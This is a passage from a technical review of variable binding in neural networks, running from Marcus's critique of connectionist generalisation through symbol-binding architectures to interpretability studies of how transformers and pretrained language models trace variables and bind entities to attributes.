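where η is a small constant, δⱼ is an error signal at the receiving unit and xᵢ is the activity of the sending unit. The input unit for "wo" was off throughout training, so its xᵢ was always 0 and its outgoing weights never changed from their random starting values. The output unit for "wo" did receive training, but only to stay off, because "wo" was never the right answer. Marcus argued that extra units or layers would make no difference.

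Marcus had already set out the general argument in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), noting that people who learn "if glork then frum" and then "glork" can infer "frum". He also trained Elman's network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", then gave it "a blicket is a". People would continue with "blicket", but the network did not. It still failed after Marcus trained it on the new word in sentences like "the bee sniffs the blicket", because the word's output unit had never learned to repeat it in sentences of the form "a rose is a rose".

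One remedy is to describe each syllable by features that many syllables share, such as whether its consonant is voiced, so that a new syllable activates units that already have some training. This works only if the training covered the contrasts that matter in the test, and the second and third infant experiments ruled that out. Marcus reported that networks with phonetic features also failed on those materials.

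### Copying binary numbers

Marcus's simplest example has no grammar or sequence in it. A network has four input units and four output units, one for each digit of a binary number, with some hidden units in between. It has to learn from these examples:

| Input | Correct output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

People usually answer 1111, but Marcus's network generally answered 1110. It was trained only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and it never learned to copy a final 1.

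This happens because each output unit learns from its own errors. The error signal for the last unit depends on the difference between its target and its actual output, (t₄ − y₄), and not on the other three targets. While the other three units learn to copy their digits, the last unit learns only to output 0. Output units can influence one another indirectly by changing the hidden units they share, but the network must still learn how to get from the hidden units to the last digit separately from the other digits.

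The answer 1110 is reasonable, since the last digit was 0 in every example. Marcus objected that the learning rule has no preference for treating all four positions alike, as people do in this task. He did not consider the rule faulty.

A natural suspicion is that the network only needs some experience with a final 1. To test this, Marcus added a fifth input unit that told the network whether to copy a number or to invert it by changing every 1 to 0 and every 0 to 1. He trained it to invert all 16 possible numbers but to copy only those ending in 0. The training for the last output unit then covered three of four cases:

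| Instruction | Last input digit | Last output digit |
|---|---|---|
| invert | 0 | 1 |
| invert | 1 | 0 |
| copy | 0 | 0 |
| copy | 1 | never shown |

The network still failed to copy 1111. The three known cases fit a simple rule, "output 1 only when inverting a 0", and nothing in the last unit's training favours the more complicated rule that people would infer from the other digits.

Marcus accepted that some neural networks could learn to copy. For example, a network that represents a whole number by the activity of a single unit and computes y = w × x can copy any number if training on a few numbers sets w to 1. Because it has only one weight to learn, it must treat all values alike and can't learn an arbitrary mapping, such as the one from names in a phone book to numbers. In Marcus's view, a network like this implements a rule over a variable, so it is not an alternative to such rules.

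The four-digit network has a limited kind of binding. It links each of the first three output digits to the current value of the matching input digit, even in combinations it has not seen. But the link is domain-specific, because it covers only the values that appeared in each position during training.

### Elman and Seidenberg's replies

According to Marcus, Elman replied in 1998 that networks do not need a separate unit for each word. If a word is a pattern across many units, a new word can activate units that training has already changed. Marcus objected that this brings back the superposition catastrophe when several next words are possible, because the combined pattern for two words may fit two other words equally well. In Elman's own 1988 experiments with random 10-digit codes for words, the network still made many mistakes after five passes through 10,000 sentences.

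In 1999, Mark Seidenberg and Elman trained a recurrent network with a teaching signal that indicated whether two syllables were the same, and the network then distinguished the infants' patterns. Marcus replied that the teacher had applied the rule in question, "if x = y, then output 1", and that Seidenberg and Elman had not explained how a brain might supply such a teacher. This objection is fair if the network is meant to explain how the infants learned, since nobody told them which syllables matched. But it does not show that the trained network contains a rule. A person who rewards a crow for choosing matching pictures also applies a rule, and we cannot infer from this what the crow learns.

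Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes built a network that learned new sentences faster when they followed a pattern it had already learned. Marcus and Shoba Bandi Rao tested one of its predictions on infants. After learning "wo fe wo", the network treated "fe wo wo" as more familiar than "fe wo fe", apparently because "wo" had also come last in the sentence it learned. Infants looked longer at "fe wo wo", which suggests that they found its ABB pattern less familiar.

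Other networks succeeded, but Marcus argued that they did so by implementing variables. Thomas Shultz, for example, used one unit for each position in the sentence, whose activity level indicated the syllable, with 1 for "ga" and 3 for "li". Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus compared two versions of a network and found that only the one with a short-term store and a built-in comparison captured the infant results. By this stage the dispute was partly about words, because both sides had examples of networks that generalised but disagreed about whether those networks counted as having rules.

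### When ordinary networks learn "same" and "different"

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, accept Marcus's result about networks with a separate unit for each item or property, and attribute it to that way of representing items. In their experiments, each item was a random vector, so every item activated all the units and no unit stayed at 0 throughout training. Some vectors were also pretrained on other tasks, which gave them structure corresponding to properties such as colour. None of the test items appeared in training.

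A small network can in principle decide whether any two vectors are the same. To compare a = (3, 1) with b = (2, 5), it computes a − b = (1, −4) and b − a = (−1, 4), replaces the negative numbers with 0 and adds up the rest to get 1 + 4 = 5. For identical vectors, every difference is 0, so the total is 0. The same weights work for any numbers. The experiments tested whether training on a limited set of examples would find weights that worked for new items.

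Geiger and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on pairs labelled as same or different. It did better than chance on new items almost immediately and became nearly perfect after more than 1,000 examples. Pretrained vectors made it learn faster but were not necessary.

Geiger and colleagues then trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers and forgets, on only correct ABA sequences. Given a new item x, the network had to continue with a different item and then x again. A standard language model chooses its next word from a fixed list, so it can't produce a word that was never in its training data. They therefore had the network predict a vector, and counted the item with the closest vector as its answer.

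The LSTM succeeded, but it needed tens of thousands of training examples, including many repetitions of the same 380 sequences, whereas the infants had heard 48 sentences. The network also mastered its training sequences long before it could extend the pattern to new items, so good performance on familiar symbols was weak evidence that it had learned the rule.

In a further task, networks had to judge whether two pairs showed the same relation, meaning that both contained matching items or both contained different ones. A network with two hidden layers needed more than 20,000 examples. When the researchers connected three copies of the network that had already learned "same" and "different", the combined network performed better than chance with no further training and almost perfectly within 2,000 examples. But the researchers arranged the copies by hand, so the network did not have to discover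 that the task could be split this way.

In these experiments, two occurrences of an item always had exactly the same vector, whereas two camera images of the same apple always differ slightly. The researchers also reported results for the best of many settings for each network. And although the test items were new, their vectors had the same length and came from the same kind of random process, so the experiments did not test the network on an unfamiliar kind of input. The experiments still refute the broader claim that a network needs built-in symbolic operations to generalise sameness to new items. But judging that two items match is only part of binding. In the ABA task, the network must also keep the first item and produce it again two places later.

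Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) still defend the older criticism in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*. They argue that it applies to modern learned vectors "without modification", and that adding parameters can't give a network an operation over variables if its design has none. They propose a computer memory with exact built-in binding, but they did not compare it with language models. The argument about inactive units is harder to apply to language models. A token that never occurred in training would have an untrained vector, but the model can represent a new word such as "blicket" as a series of familiar tokens.

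### A network with a memory for variables

Geiger's networks needed a lot of data to learn simple rules. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, tried to reduce the amount needed by building a binding mechanism into the network. Their Emergent Symbol Binding Network has two streams. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and an LSTM controller must work out the answer without ever receiving the images or their vectors.

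The streams meet only in a memory with two columns. At each step, the network adds a row containing a *key*, which the controller produces, and a *value*, the vector of the current image. The key works as a variable, such as "the first image", and the image vector is its current value.

Before adding the row, the network compares the current image z with every image vector vᵢ already in memory. As in attention, softmax turns the dot products into weights, which the network uses here to average the keys:

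wᵢ = softmax(vᵢ · z)

retrieved key = w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + …

At the next step, the controller receives this average, scaled by a learned gate, along with a confidence score for the match. The lookup therefore goes from an item to its variable, the reverse of dereferencing.

Consider a puzzle with λ # λ in its first row and Ω & in its second, where the network has to choose the missing last image. The choices are &, Ω, λ and %. The controller should receive roughly the following:

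| Step | Image | Match in memory | What the controller receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | λ | memory is empty | zeros |
| 2 | # | none | key 1, low confidence |
| 3 | λ | image 1 | key 1, high confidence |
| 4 | Ω | none | a mixture of keys, low confidence |
| 5 | & | none | a mixture of keys, low confidence |
| 6 | & (choice 1) | image 5 | key 5, high confidence |
| 7 | Ω (choice 2) | image 4 | key 4, high confidence |
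| 8 | λ (choice 3) | images 1 and 3 | a mixture of keys 1 and 3, high confidence |
| 9 | % (choice 4) | none | a mixture of keys, low confidence |

At step 3, key 1 comes back, which shows that the third image in the row repeats the first. The first image of the second row has key 4, so the right answer is Ω, the choice that brings back key 4. If the puzzle had five new images in the same arrangement, the controller would receive almost the same sequence, so it can apply what it learned from one set of images to another.

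### Training on five images and testing on 95

Webb and colleagues used 100 images, each of a different written character, and four tasks. In the *same/different* task, the network judged whether two images matched. In *relational match-to-sample*, it chose which of two pairs had the same relation as a sample pair. In *distribution-of-three*, it saw three images in one row and two of them in the next, and had to pick the missing one. The *identity rules* task was the puzzle above, with the patterns ABA, ABB and AAA.

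They withheld some of the images from training and tested only on those. In the hardest version, they withheld 95 of the 100 images. For the same/different task they withheld 98, which left two images and only four training problems. The scores are averages over ten trained networks.

| Task | Images withheld | Memory network | Transformer | LSTM | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same/different | 98 | 100% | 72.3% | 54.8% | 50% |
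| Relational match-to-sample | 95 | 95.0% | 79.8% | 60.7% | 50% |
| Distribution-of-three | 95 | 99.7% | 32.1% | 34.8% | 25% |
| Identity rules | 95 | 99.2% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 25% |

The ordinary networks did much better when training included more images. With 85 withheld, the transformer scored at least 92% on every task, and the LSTM's scores were similar. Webb and colleagues concluded that human-like abstraction requires a capacity for variable binding. Their comparison shows that a network with this capacity built in needs much less data, but not that other networks can't learn the rules. The transformer was also small, with a single layer, and was trained only on these puzzles.

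To find out what the controller had learned, the researchers examined one network's keys on the distribution-of-three task. The keys for the first three positions were nearly the same for training images and new ones. When an image appeared again, the network retrieved the key from its first appearance. This supports the idea that the keys stand for positions, regardless of which images occupy them.

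The network does very well on the test of new values, at least for single characters. Webb and colleagues did not test whether it could transfer what it learned to new rules or new kinds of input. They trained a separate network for each task, and every problem had a single rule and one object per image. They also supplied the binding operation, as Smolensky did with tensor products, although training determined what the keys represented.

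### Which parts the network needs

An external memory is not enough for a network to apply rules to new symbols. The Neural Turing Machine, an earlier network with such a memory, scored only 64.9% on identity rules with 95 images withheld. Its controller receives the image vectors directly, so it can learn rules that depend on particular images. *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020), which describes an early test of the memory network, also attributes that network's success to the separation of its two streams. In that test, the Neural Turing Machine did only slightly better than an LSTM without external memory.

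The memory network did not depend much on a good encoder. When Webb and colleagues replaced the encoder with a single layer of random, untrained weights, the network scored 100% on identity rules with 95 images withheld. The same change lowered the transformer's score from 67.1% to 27.5%. The memory network only has to detect that two vectors match, and random weights still give identical images identical vectors.

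Without the confidence score, accuracy on the same/different task fell to 50%. At the second image, the memory contains only one row, and softmax must give that row a weight of 1, however poor the match. The retrieved key is therefore the same whether the two images are the same or different. Removing the score had little effect on final accuracy in the other tasks. Starting the memory with one learned row could also replace the score, because a new image could match that row instead.

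The main results depended on a rescaling step as well as on the separation of the streams. This step, which helped nearly all the networks, rescales each number in the image vectors using its average and spread across the images in the problem. Without it, the memory network still scored 95.2% on identity rules with 95 images withheld, but it scored only 62.0% on distribution-of-three and failed to learn same/different at all.

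The LSTM controller is easier to replace. In *VSA-based Positional Encoding Can Replace Recurrent Networks in Emergent Symbol Binding*, Carzaniga, Hersche and colleagues used a simple feedforward network instead. The controller still needs information about its position in the problem, and a feedforward network has no memory of earlier steps, so they added a vector for the current position to each retrieved key. With suitable activation functions, their version matched or exceeded the original results.

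Giancarlo Kerg and colleagues simplified the design further in 2022. They removed the keys and the step-by-step memory, calculated the similarity of every pair of images, and gave the table of scores to a feedforward network. The resulting network generalised to new images better than existing designs on several of these tasks. Similarity scores may therefore be enough input for the later part of the network on such puzzles.

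### The Abstractor and the relational bottleneck

Webb, Cohen and others later named the principle these designs share the *relational bottleneck*. One part of the network compares the inputs, and the part that learns the rule receives only the results. The rule therefore can't depend on what a particular image looks like.

The Abstractor, which Awni Altabaa, Webb and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the principle to a transformer. In ordinary attention, the output at position i is a weighted average of vectors computed from the items themselves:

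ordinary attention: outputᵢ = wᵢ₁v(x₁) + wᵢ₂v(x₂) + …

Abstractor: outputᵢ = wᵢ₁s₁ + wᵢ₂s₂ + …

The Abstractor still computes its weights by comparing the items' queries and keys, but it uses them to average learned vectors s₁, s₂ and so on, which are the same for every input. In the simplest version, each vector belongs to a position in the sequence. These vectors have the same role as the keys in the memory network.

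Suppose attention picks out exact matches. For λ # λ, the third item matches positions 1 and 3, so the output at position 3 is (s₁ + s₃)/2. For Ω & Ω, the output is the same, although the two sequences have no item in common. For λ # #, the output is (s₂ + s₃)/2. A later layer can use these vectors to distinguish ABA from ABB without information about the characters. Researchers have since found attention heads with a similar function in language models that complete such patterns.

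Unlike the original memory network, the Abstractor processes all positions at once. It can also learn comparisons other than similarity. Queries and keys have different learned weights, so the score for comparing a with b can differ from the score for comparing b with a. Relations such as "greater than" require this difference. On tasks such as sorting random objects, the Abstractor needed far fewer training examples than a standard transformer.

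Both designs gain this efficiency by withholding information that other tasks need. To answer a question about the colour of Ana's cup, a network must find the matching name and then retrieve the word "blue". Similarity scores and position vectors do not contain that word, so the network needs another way to retrieve it. Webb and colleagues left open whether the streams must be strictly separated, and suggested that training might only encourage the separation.

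## A small transformer that learns to trace variable assignments

Wu and colleagues tested whether a standard transformer could learn variable binding without the kind of built-in memory that Webb and colleagues gave their network. They trained a small model from scratch to read programs and report the value of a variable, and they examined its internal mechanism at many points during training.

### The task

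Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 each assign a digit or an earlier variable to a variable, and the last asks for the value of one variable. This is a shortened example:

```
k=3
m=k
b=8
q=b
z=q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z. The line z=q leads to q, q=b leads to b, and b=8 gives the answer, 8. This chain has three assignments, or "hops". The lines k=3 and m=k form a distractor chain, which the model has to ignore. In the full programs, the queried chain had one to four hops, and some distractors branched off it, as m=b would here.

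In early trials, models learned to answer without tracing the assignments. If one chain was usually the longest, for example, a model could output the digit that chain led to. Wu and colleagues therefore changed how they generated programs. Each line had a 30% chance of assigning a digit. Otherwise it extended an existing chain, and the chance of choosing a chain was proportional to the cube of its length, so a chain of three lines was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. This produced several long chains per program. Questions with one, two, three and four hops were equally common.

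The model had 12 layers, each with eight attention heads, and 37.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It trained only on 450,000 programs, going through them 15 times and learning to predict each next character. Wu and colleagues tested it on 49,000 programs generated the same way but kept out of training.

### From guessing to tracing

For the first 800 training steps, accuracy was about 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing randomly among ten digits. The model had learned only that the answer was a digit.

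Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed near that level until about step 14,000. The model now tended to output the digit on line 1, or the one on line 2 if that line had a digit. It was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% of the time when it was on line 2. This shortcut works fairly well because line 1 always assigns a digit, having no earlier variable to refer to, and because long chains tend to start early. It works less well for one-hop questions, whose answers can be on any line.

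After that, accuracy rose sharply again and eventually passed 99.9%. The final model did well at every chain length and answer position. Five more training runs with different starting weights went through the same three phases.

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation for plateaus of this kind. Training adjusts a head's score for a token in proportion to

A × (g − ḡ)

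where A is the attention the token already receives, g measures how the error would change if the token received more, and ḡ is the average of g over all tokens, weighted by attention. With the same value in brackets, a useful token with an attention weight of 0.001 produces only a hundredth of the learning signal that it would at 0.1. A head that has settled on some easy pattern therefore learns very slowly to attend elsewhere. In Zhao and Du's own small transformer, attention went first to symbols such as "=" and later moved to the variables, and accuracy rose rapidly when it did. This may be only part of the explanation for the plateau at 56%. The shortcut and the tracing mechanism in Wu and colleagues' model turned out to use different layers, and a head that is stuck on line 1 does not prevent other heads from learning.

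### Following the digit through the layers

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to find out how the finished model traces a chain. For the example above, they would run the model with b=5 instead of b=8, copy states from that run into the original run, and see which ones changed the answer to 5.

When the answer was not on one of the first two lines, the digit moved along the chain from line to line. In layers 6 to 9, patching was effective at the tokens to the right of the equals signs. By layer 10, it was effective at the variable in the query. Patching individual heads showed which of them moved the digit (head 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6):

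| Where the digit arrives | Heads that carry it |
|---|---|
| the b in q=b | 6.5 and, to a lesser extent, 7.7 |
| the q in z=q, and then the z in the query | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| the final colon, where the model gives its answer | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 contributed to both the second and the third hop, so the model does not have a separate head for each. In the longest chains, which had four hops, the signal disappeared after the second assignment, although the model still answered correctly. This may be because the digit travels by several routes, so patching one would leave the others intact.

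A head at the b in q=b can find the 8 only if the vector at the 8 contains the name b as well as the digit. Wu and colleagues looked for both in the vectors to the right of the equals signs. They reduced each vector from 512 numbers to 256 components, then trained one classifier to predict the digit and another to predict the variable to the left of the equals sign. With a penalty on using many components, the digit classifier used 10 and the name classifier used 26.

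They then swapped only these components between programs. Swapping the 10 components for digits changed the answer as predicted 92.17% of the time. Swapping the 26 components for names, which should change the variable that the model looks up, worked 87.08% of the time. The names seem to work like memory addresses and the digits like the contents of memory. On this reading, the 8 in b=8 is a position labelled b that contains 8. At the b in q=b, the model finds that position and copies the 8, so this b becomes a position labelled q that contains 8. The model can then do the same at the q in z=q.

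The comparison with computer memory is limited because the model apparently doesn't keep an up-to-date table of all variables in one place. Wu and colleagues trained probes to read the value of every variable from the vector at the end of each line. Even at the best layer, the probes got only 30.87% of the assigned variables right, and the complete list of variables right 8.90% of the time. The values may instead be spread over the lines that assign them.

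### The shortcut that stayed

The digit takes a different route when the answer is on line 1. For chains of two, three or four hops, the model copies it straight to the final colon in layer 1, before it could have traced the chain. One-hop programs seem to use both routes. Patching the colon at layer 2 changed the model's answer in over 80% of programs with the answer on line 1, and continued to do so through the end of training. The shortcut for line 2 mattered only early in training.

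Wu and colleagues conclude that the tracing mechanism developed on top of the line-1 shortcut and overrides it when necessary. The digit on line 1 is in effect a default answer. This causes no errors on the training programs, so training puts little pressure on the model to remove it.

The fixed length of the programs probably helped the shortcut survive, because it always put the first digit at the same distance from the final colon. Kawata, Song and colleagues studied a simpler case of the same conflict in *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025). In their task, a special token occurs twice, and the model has to repeat whatever followed it the first time. Every training sequence had the same number of filler tokens, ℓ, before each occurrence. A model could therefore find the answer either by matching the special token or by going to the middle of the sequence.

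Kawata and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer, after a simplified form of training, contains a mixture of both rules. Their relative strength depends on

R = (largest value of q/ℓ) / (sum of all values of q/ℓ)

where q is the share of training sequences with a given ℓ. If ℓ is always 3, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, R is about 0.27. A lower R favours matching, because each new length requires a different positional rule, whereas the matching rule is the same for all of them. By analogy, programs of varied length might have weakened the line-1 shortcut.

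Shortcuts do not always persist like this. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) also trained small transformers on data with a shortcut, and 96–100% of the attention heads in its two-layer models had switched to the true rule by the time the models generalised.

The surviving shortcut matters when program length changes. Wu and colleagues tested their model on programs with 2 to 25 assignments. It remained accurate at every length if the answer was on line 2 or later. If the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A system that applied one general rule would not treat line 1 differently. The claim that the model learned such a rule is therefore well supported for the mechanism in the middle layers, but too strong for the model as a whole.

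The original test set could not have revealed this problem because all its programs were the same length as those used in training. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of how little one can conclude from a high score. Two-layer transformers trained to sort lists of 16 numbers all reached 100% accuracy, but each had learned one of two methods, depending on its starting weights. Models that used both attention layers could also sort longer lists almost perfectly. Those that sorted with only one layer could not, and they failed even on short lists of consecutive numbers such as 41, 42 and 43. Ordinary tests missed this weakness because random lists of 16 rarely contain many numbers so close together, while longer lists contain more of them.

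### Longer chains

Wu and colleagues also tested the model on chains of up to 13 hops, although it had trained on chains of at most four. Accuracy stayed high unless the answer was on the first two lines, in which case it fell as chains grew longer. This is good evidence that the model did not rely on memorised patterns, but it may overstate the model's skill at tracing. If the programs still had 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain would leave only three lines for distractors, so a cruder rule such as following the longest chain would also succeed.

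It is also unclear how the model could complete 13 hops in the few layers where patching showed the digit moving. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, found a way for a transformer to cover several hops per layer. They gave pretrained language models similar programs with nouns in place of digits, and had them answer without writing out any steps. Each program had three chains, and 13 models could follow chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines at 80% accuracy. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, dropped from 83.5% on three-line chains to 41.5% on five-line chains. Guessing among the three nouns would give 33%.

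Jin and colleagues then froze Qwen3-8B and trained a small adjustment to its vectors at layer 14, using 65,537 new parameters. On programs with two chains of 24 lines each, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 99%. The adjustment acts on each token separately, so the model's existing attention heads must still move all the information between lines.

With the adjustment in place, each line gets information from earlier lines about which chain it belongs to. Probes could read this from the first five lines of a chain after layer 16, and from all 16 after layer 22. Heads in later layers also attended further back, with the distance growing from two lines up the chain to seven. When Jin and colleagues blocked attention from each line to the one that defined its variable in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on chains of six, eight and twelve lines fell to about 50%, which is chance level when there are two chains.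 Blocking it in layers 23 to 29 had almost no effect.

A similar process might explain the 13-hop results, but Wu and colleagues' model moves the digit itself from line to line, while Qwen3-8B moves only information about the chain and keeps the noun on its original line until about layer 32 of 36. The adjustment is also fairly specific to its training. When Jin and colleagues mixed the lines of the two chains more freely, accuracy at 24 lines fell to 76.5%, and with three chains it was 58% at 16 lines.

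### New combinations and new names

To check for memorisation, Wu and colleagues trained another model on data that left out 10% of the possible variable-digit pairs. The data might leave out b=8, for instance, but still include b and 8 in other pairs. The new model's accuracy on the test set, which included the missing pairs, was close to the original model's.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, tested new combinations more strictly with a two-layer transformer. The model had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Either number could be replaced by one of 12 variables, as in f=17, f+19, where the answer is 36. During training, the variables a and b never came first in a sum. The model still got 99.6% of sums right when variables appeared in positions where they had never appeared in training. It also got 99.4% right on pairs of numbers it had never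 added in training, either directly or through variables.

This model looks up variables in much the same way as the larger one, but in a single hop. The first layer copies each variable's name to the position of the number assigned to it, and copies the names in the sum to the position of the final "=". The second layer copies the numbers with matching names to the "=" position, and its feedforward network adds them. That network receives nearly the same input whether the sum contains variables or plain numbers, so what the model learned about adding numbers also works for variables. Exoo and colleagues inserted blank tokens at random among the assignments so that the model could not rely on numbers having fixed positions.

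These tests used only the 26 names and ten values that Wu and colleagues' model was trained on. It would probably fail with a 27th name, for the reason Marcus gave about new syllables. In terms of the four tests of binding, the model can handle new pairings of known symbols and most longer programs, but there is no evidence that it can bind new symbols.

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, removed this restriction by changing the architecture. Their transformer processes one copy of the input for each variable. In the copy for b, every b becomes a token meaning "this variable", and every other variable becomes a token meaning "some other variable". The same weights process all the copies, which also exchange information. Renaming b changes only the name attached to its copy, and Işık and Li proved that the output stays the same apart from the new name. The model can also accept additional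 names after training, and it did much better than earlier methods on logic problems that contained them. But the designer has to specify which symbols are variables, and each variable requires another copy of the input.

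## How pretrained language models link entities to their attributes

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token in a huge collection of ordinary text. Nobody marked the variables for it, as Işık and Li did for theirs, or trained it only on binding problems, as Wu and colleagues did. Yet it can easily answer a question like this:

Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?

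A text may pair Ann with pie and Pete with jam. These pairings exist only in that text, so the model's vectors must somehow record which name goes with which food.

### A shared tag

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, which they called a binding ID. Pete and jam share tag 0, and Ann and pie share tag 1, whatever the names and foods happen to be. To find what Ann loves, the model looks for the food whose tag matches hers. They also proposed that the model attaches tags by simple addition:

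vector at "Ann" = f(Ann) + b(1)

vector at "pie" = g(pie) + c(1)

Here f(Ann) and g(pie) represent the words. Tag 1 has two versions, b(1) for entities and c(1) for attributes, which the model can match with each other. Unlike in the coloured shapes example, addition doesn't mix up the pairs, because each word keeps its own vector.

Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b, a model from Meta. Each text described two people living in the capitals of different countries and ended with a question about which city one of them lived in. For example, Alice lived in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand.

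Suppose another text says "Tim loves ham, Joe loves cod". If the vector at "pie" contains only the food and its tag, replacing it with the vector at "cod", which also has tag 1, should make the model answer that Ann loves cod and that Pete still loves jam. LLaMA did this. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both members of a pair, the model answered correctly about the new person and had no clear preference when asked about the person they had removed.

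The positions of tokens in the text do not seem to determine which attribute the model links to which person. LLaMA applies position information inside each attention layer, so the researchers could swap the apparent positions of the two people without changing their vectors. The answers hardly changed, though they would have switched if position determined the binding. Moving the attributes made the later one somewhat more likely, regardless of whom it belonged to.

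*Exchanging tags.* Feng and Steinhardt could not observe the tags themselves, but they could estimate the difference between two of them. They averaged the vectors for second attributes over 500 texts and subtracted the average for first attributes. The words average out, leaving d = c(1) − c(0). Adding d to "jam" and subtracting it from "pie" should exchange their tags:

g(jam) + c(0) + d = g(jam) + c(1)

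g(pie) + c(1) − d = g(pie) + c(0)

Jam now has the tag that matches Ann's. The accuracies below count the original pairings as correct, after an adjustment for the model's general preference for some answers.

| Edit | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the attributes' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
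| Same edits with random vectors | 97–98% | 100% |

An accuracy near 0 means that the bindings had switched, because a model that had only lost them would still be right half the time. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the bindings. The larger LLaMA-65b could also reason from the edited bindings. In one task it had to work out that Elizabeth lives in Paris and then apply the statement that the person living in Paris likes tan. Exchanging either set of tags alone lowered its accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and exchanging both brought it back to 71–77%.

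### Tags from other tasks

The tags seem to occupy a continuous subspace, a small set of directions within the much larger space of possible vectors, rather than forming a fixed list of labels. In an experiment with the smaller LLaMA-13b, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two pairs' tags, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added new tags made by mixing tag differences from texts with three pairs. Many mixtures worked, including some with negative amounts, but the model confused the two pairs when their tags were too close together.

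To test whether different tasks share this subspace, the researchers erased the tags in texts about three people and their countries, then inserted tags from other kinds of text. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

| Source of the tags | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same task | 88% |
| All the people first, then all the countries | 87% |
| People and the foods they like | 80% |
| Colours and shapes | 71% |
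| People and short biographies | 47% |
| No tags, or random vectors | 30–31% |

The tags still worked almost perfectly when the sentence structure changed, and fairly well when the topic changed. The biographies are a poor test because each attribute was about a sentence long, and no single token held all the information about it. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the edits worked better in larger models. They tested models from 2023 on texts with two or three pairs, and later tests with longer lists exposed a weakness.

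### The tag largely encodes order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that tag 1 mostly means "second" rather than being an arbitrary label. They gave Llama2-7B lists of seven objects in lettered boxes, such as coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and looked for the directions along which the boxes' vectors varied most. In the middle layers, the vectors lined up along one direction in the order the text mentioned the boxes, regardless of their letters.

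Dai and colleagues then moved the first box's vector along this direction in equal steps. In one example, the boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. Without the edit, the model answered coffee. After one to six steps, it answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat. It never answered coat because each position in the order covers a range along the direction, so a step can land in the same range as the previous step or skip the next range.

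Order of mention differs from token position. When the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, every later token moved but the order stayed the same, and the boxes' places along the line barely correlated with the length of the filler. This also explains why Feng and Steinhardt could shift positions without changing the answers. The vectors they moved already contained the order tags. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) adds that the model counts facts rather than entities. On this account, "pie" belongs to the second fact, although it is the fourth thing the text mentions.

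*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) traced the attention heads that Llama-7B uses to find the object in a given box, again with seven boxes. Some heads detect the position of the matching item in the list when the model processes the box's name in the question. Others pass that position to the final token, where a third group uses it to find the object and copy it. These 72 heads still matched the full model's accuracy of 66% when all other heads were replaced by their average output. Guessing would give 14%. Two versions of the model with extra training on arithmetic scored 82% and relied mainly on the same heads, which scored 72–73% on their own.

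A later experiment shows more directly that order is an intermediate step. It uses the text about Pete and Ann, where the correct answer is Ann, and a second text, "Tim loves cod, Joe loves ham. Who loves cod?" The experimenter copies the state at the final token from the second run into the first. If that state already contains the answer, the model will output "Tim". If it contains only "the first person", the model will output "Pete", which is wrong for both questions.

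*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports this third kind of answer from Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In its stories, two characters filled containers with different drinks, and the questions were about what a character believed a container held. States copied from another story in layers 34 to 52 consistently made the model answer with the drink in the corresponding place in the original story. States copied after layer 56 made it answer with the other story's drink. Between those layers, the model had dereferenced the order tag, going from "the first drink" to "beer".

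Prakash and colleagues describe a mechanism they call a *lookback*. The model copies the same order information to two places. The copy next to content the model may need works as an address, and the copy at the token where the model has to answer works as a pointer. An attention head matches the pointer with the address and copies the content. This suits a model that processes the text before the question, because the model can store addresses without working out the answer to every possible question in advance.

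### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 clauses and found that order explained the answers well only near the ends. They distinguish three ways in which a model could answer "Who loves pie?":

- The *positional* mechanism notes that "pie" is in the second clause and retrieves the name in the second clause.
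- The *lexical* mechanism keeps the word "pie" and retrieves the name from whichever clause contains it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism obtains a pointer to "Ann" and uses it to find the token "Ann".

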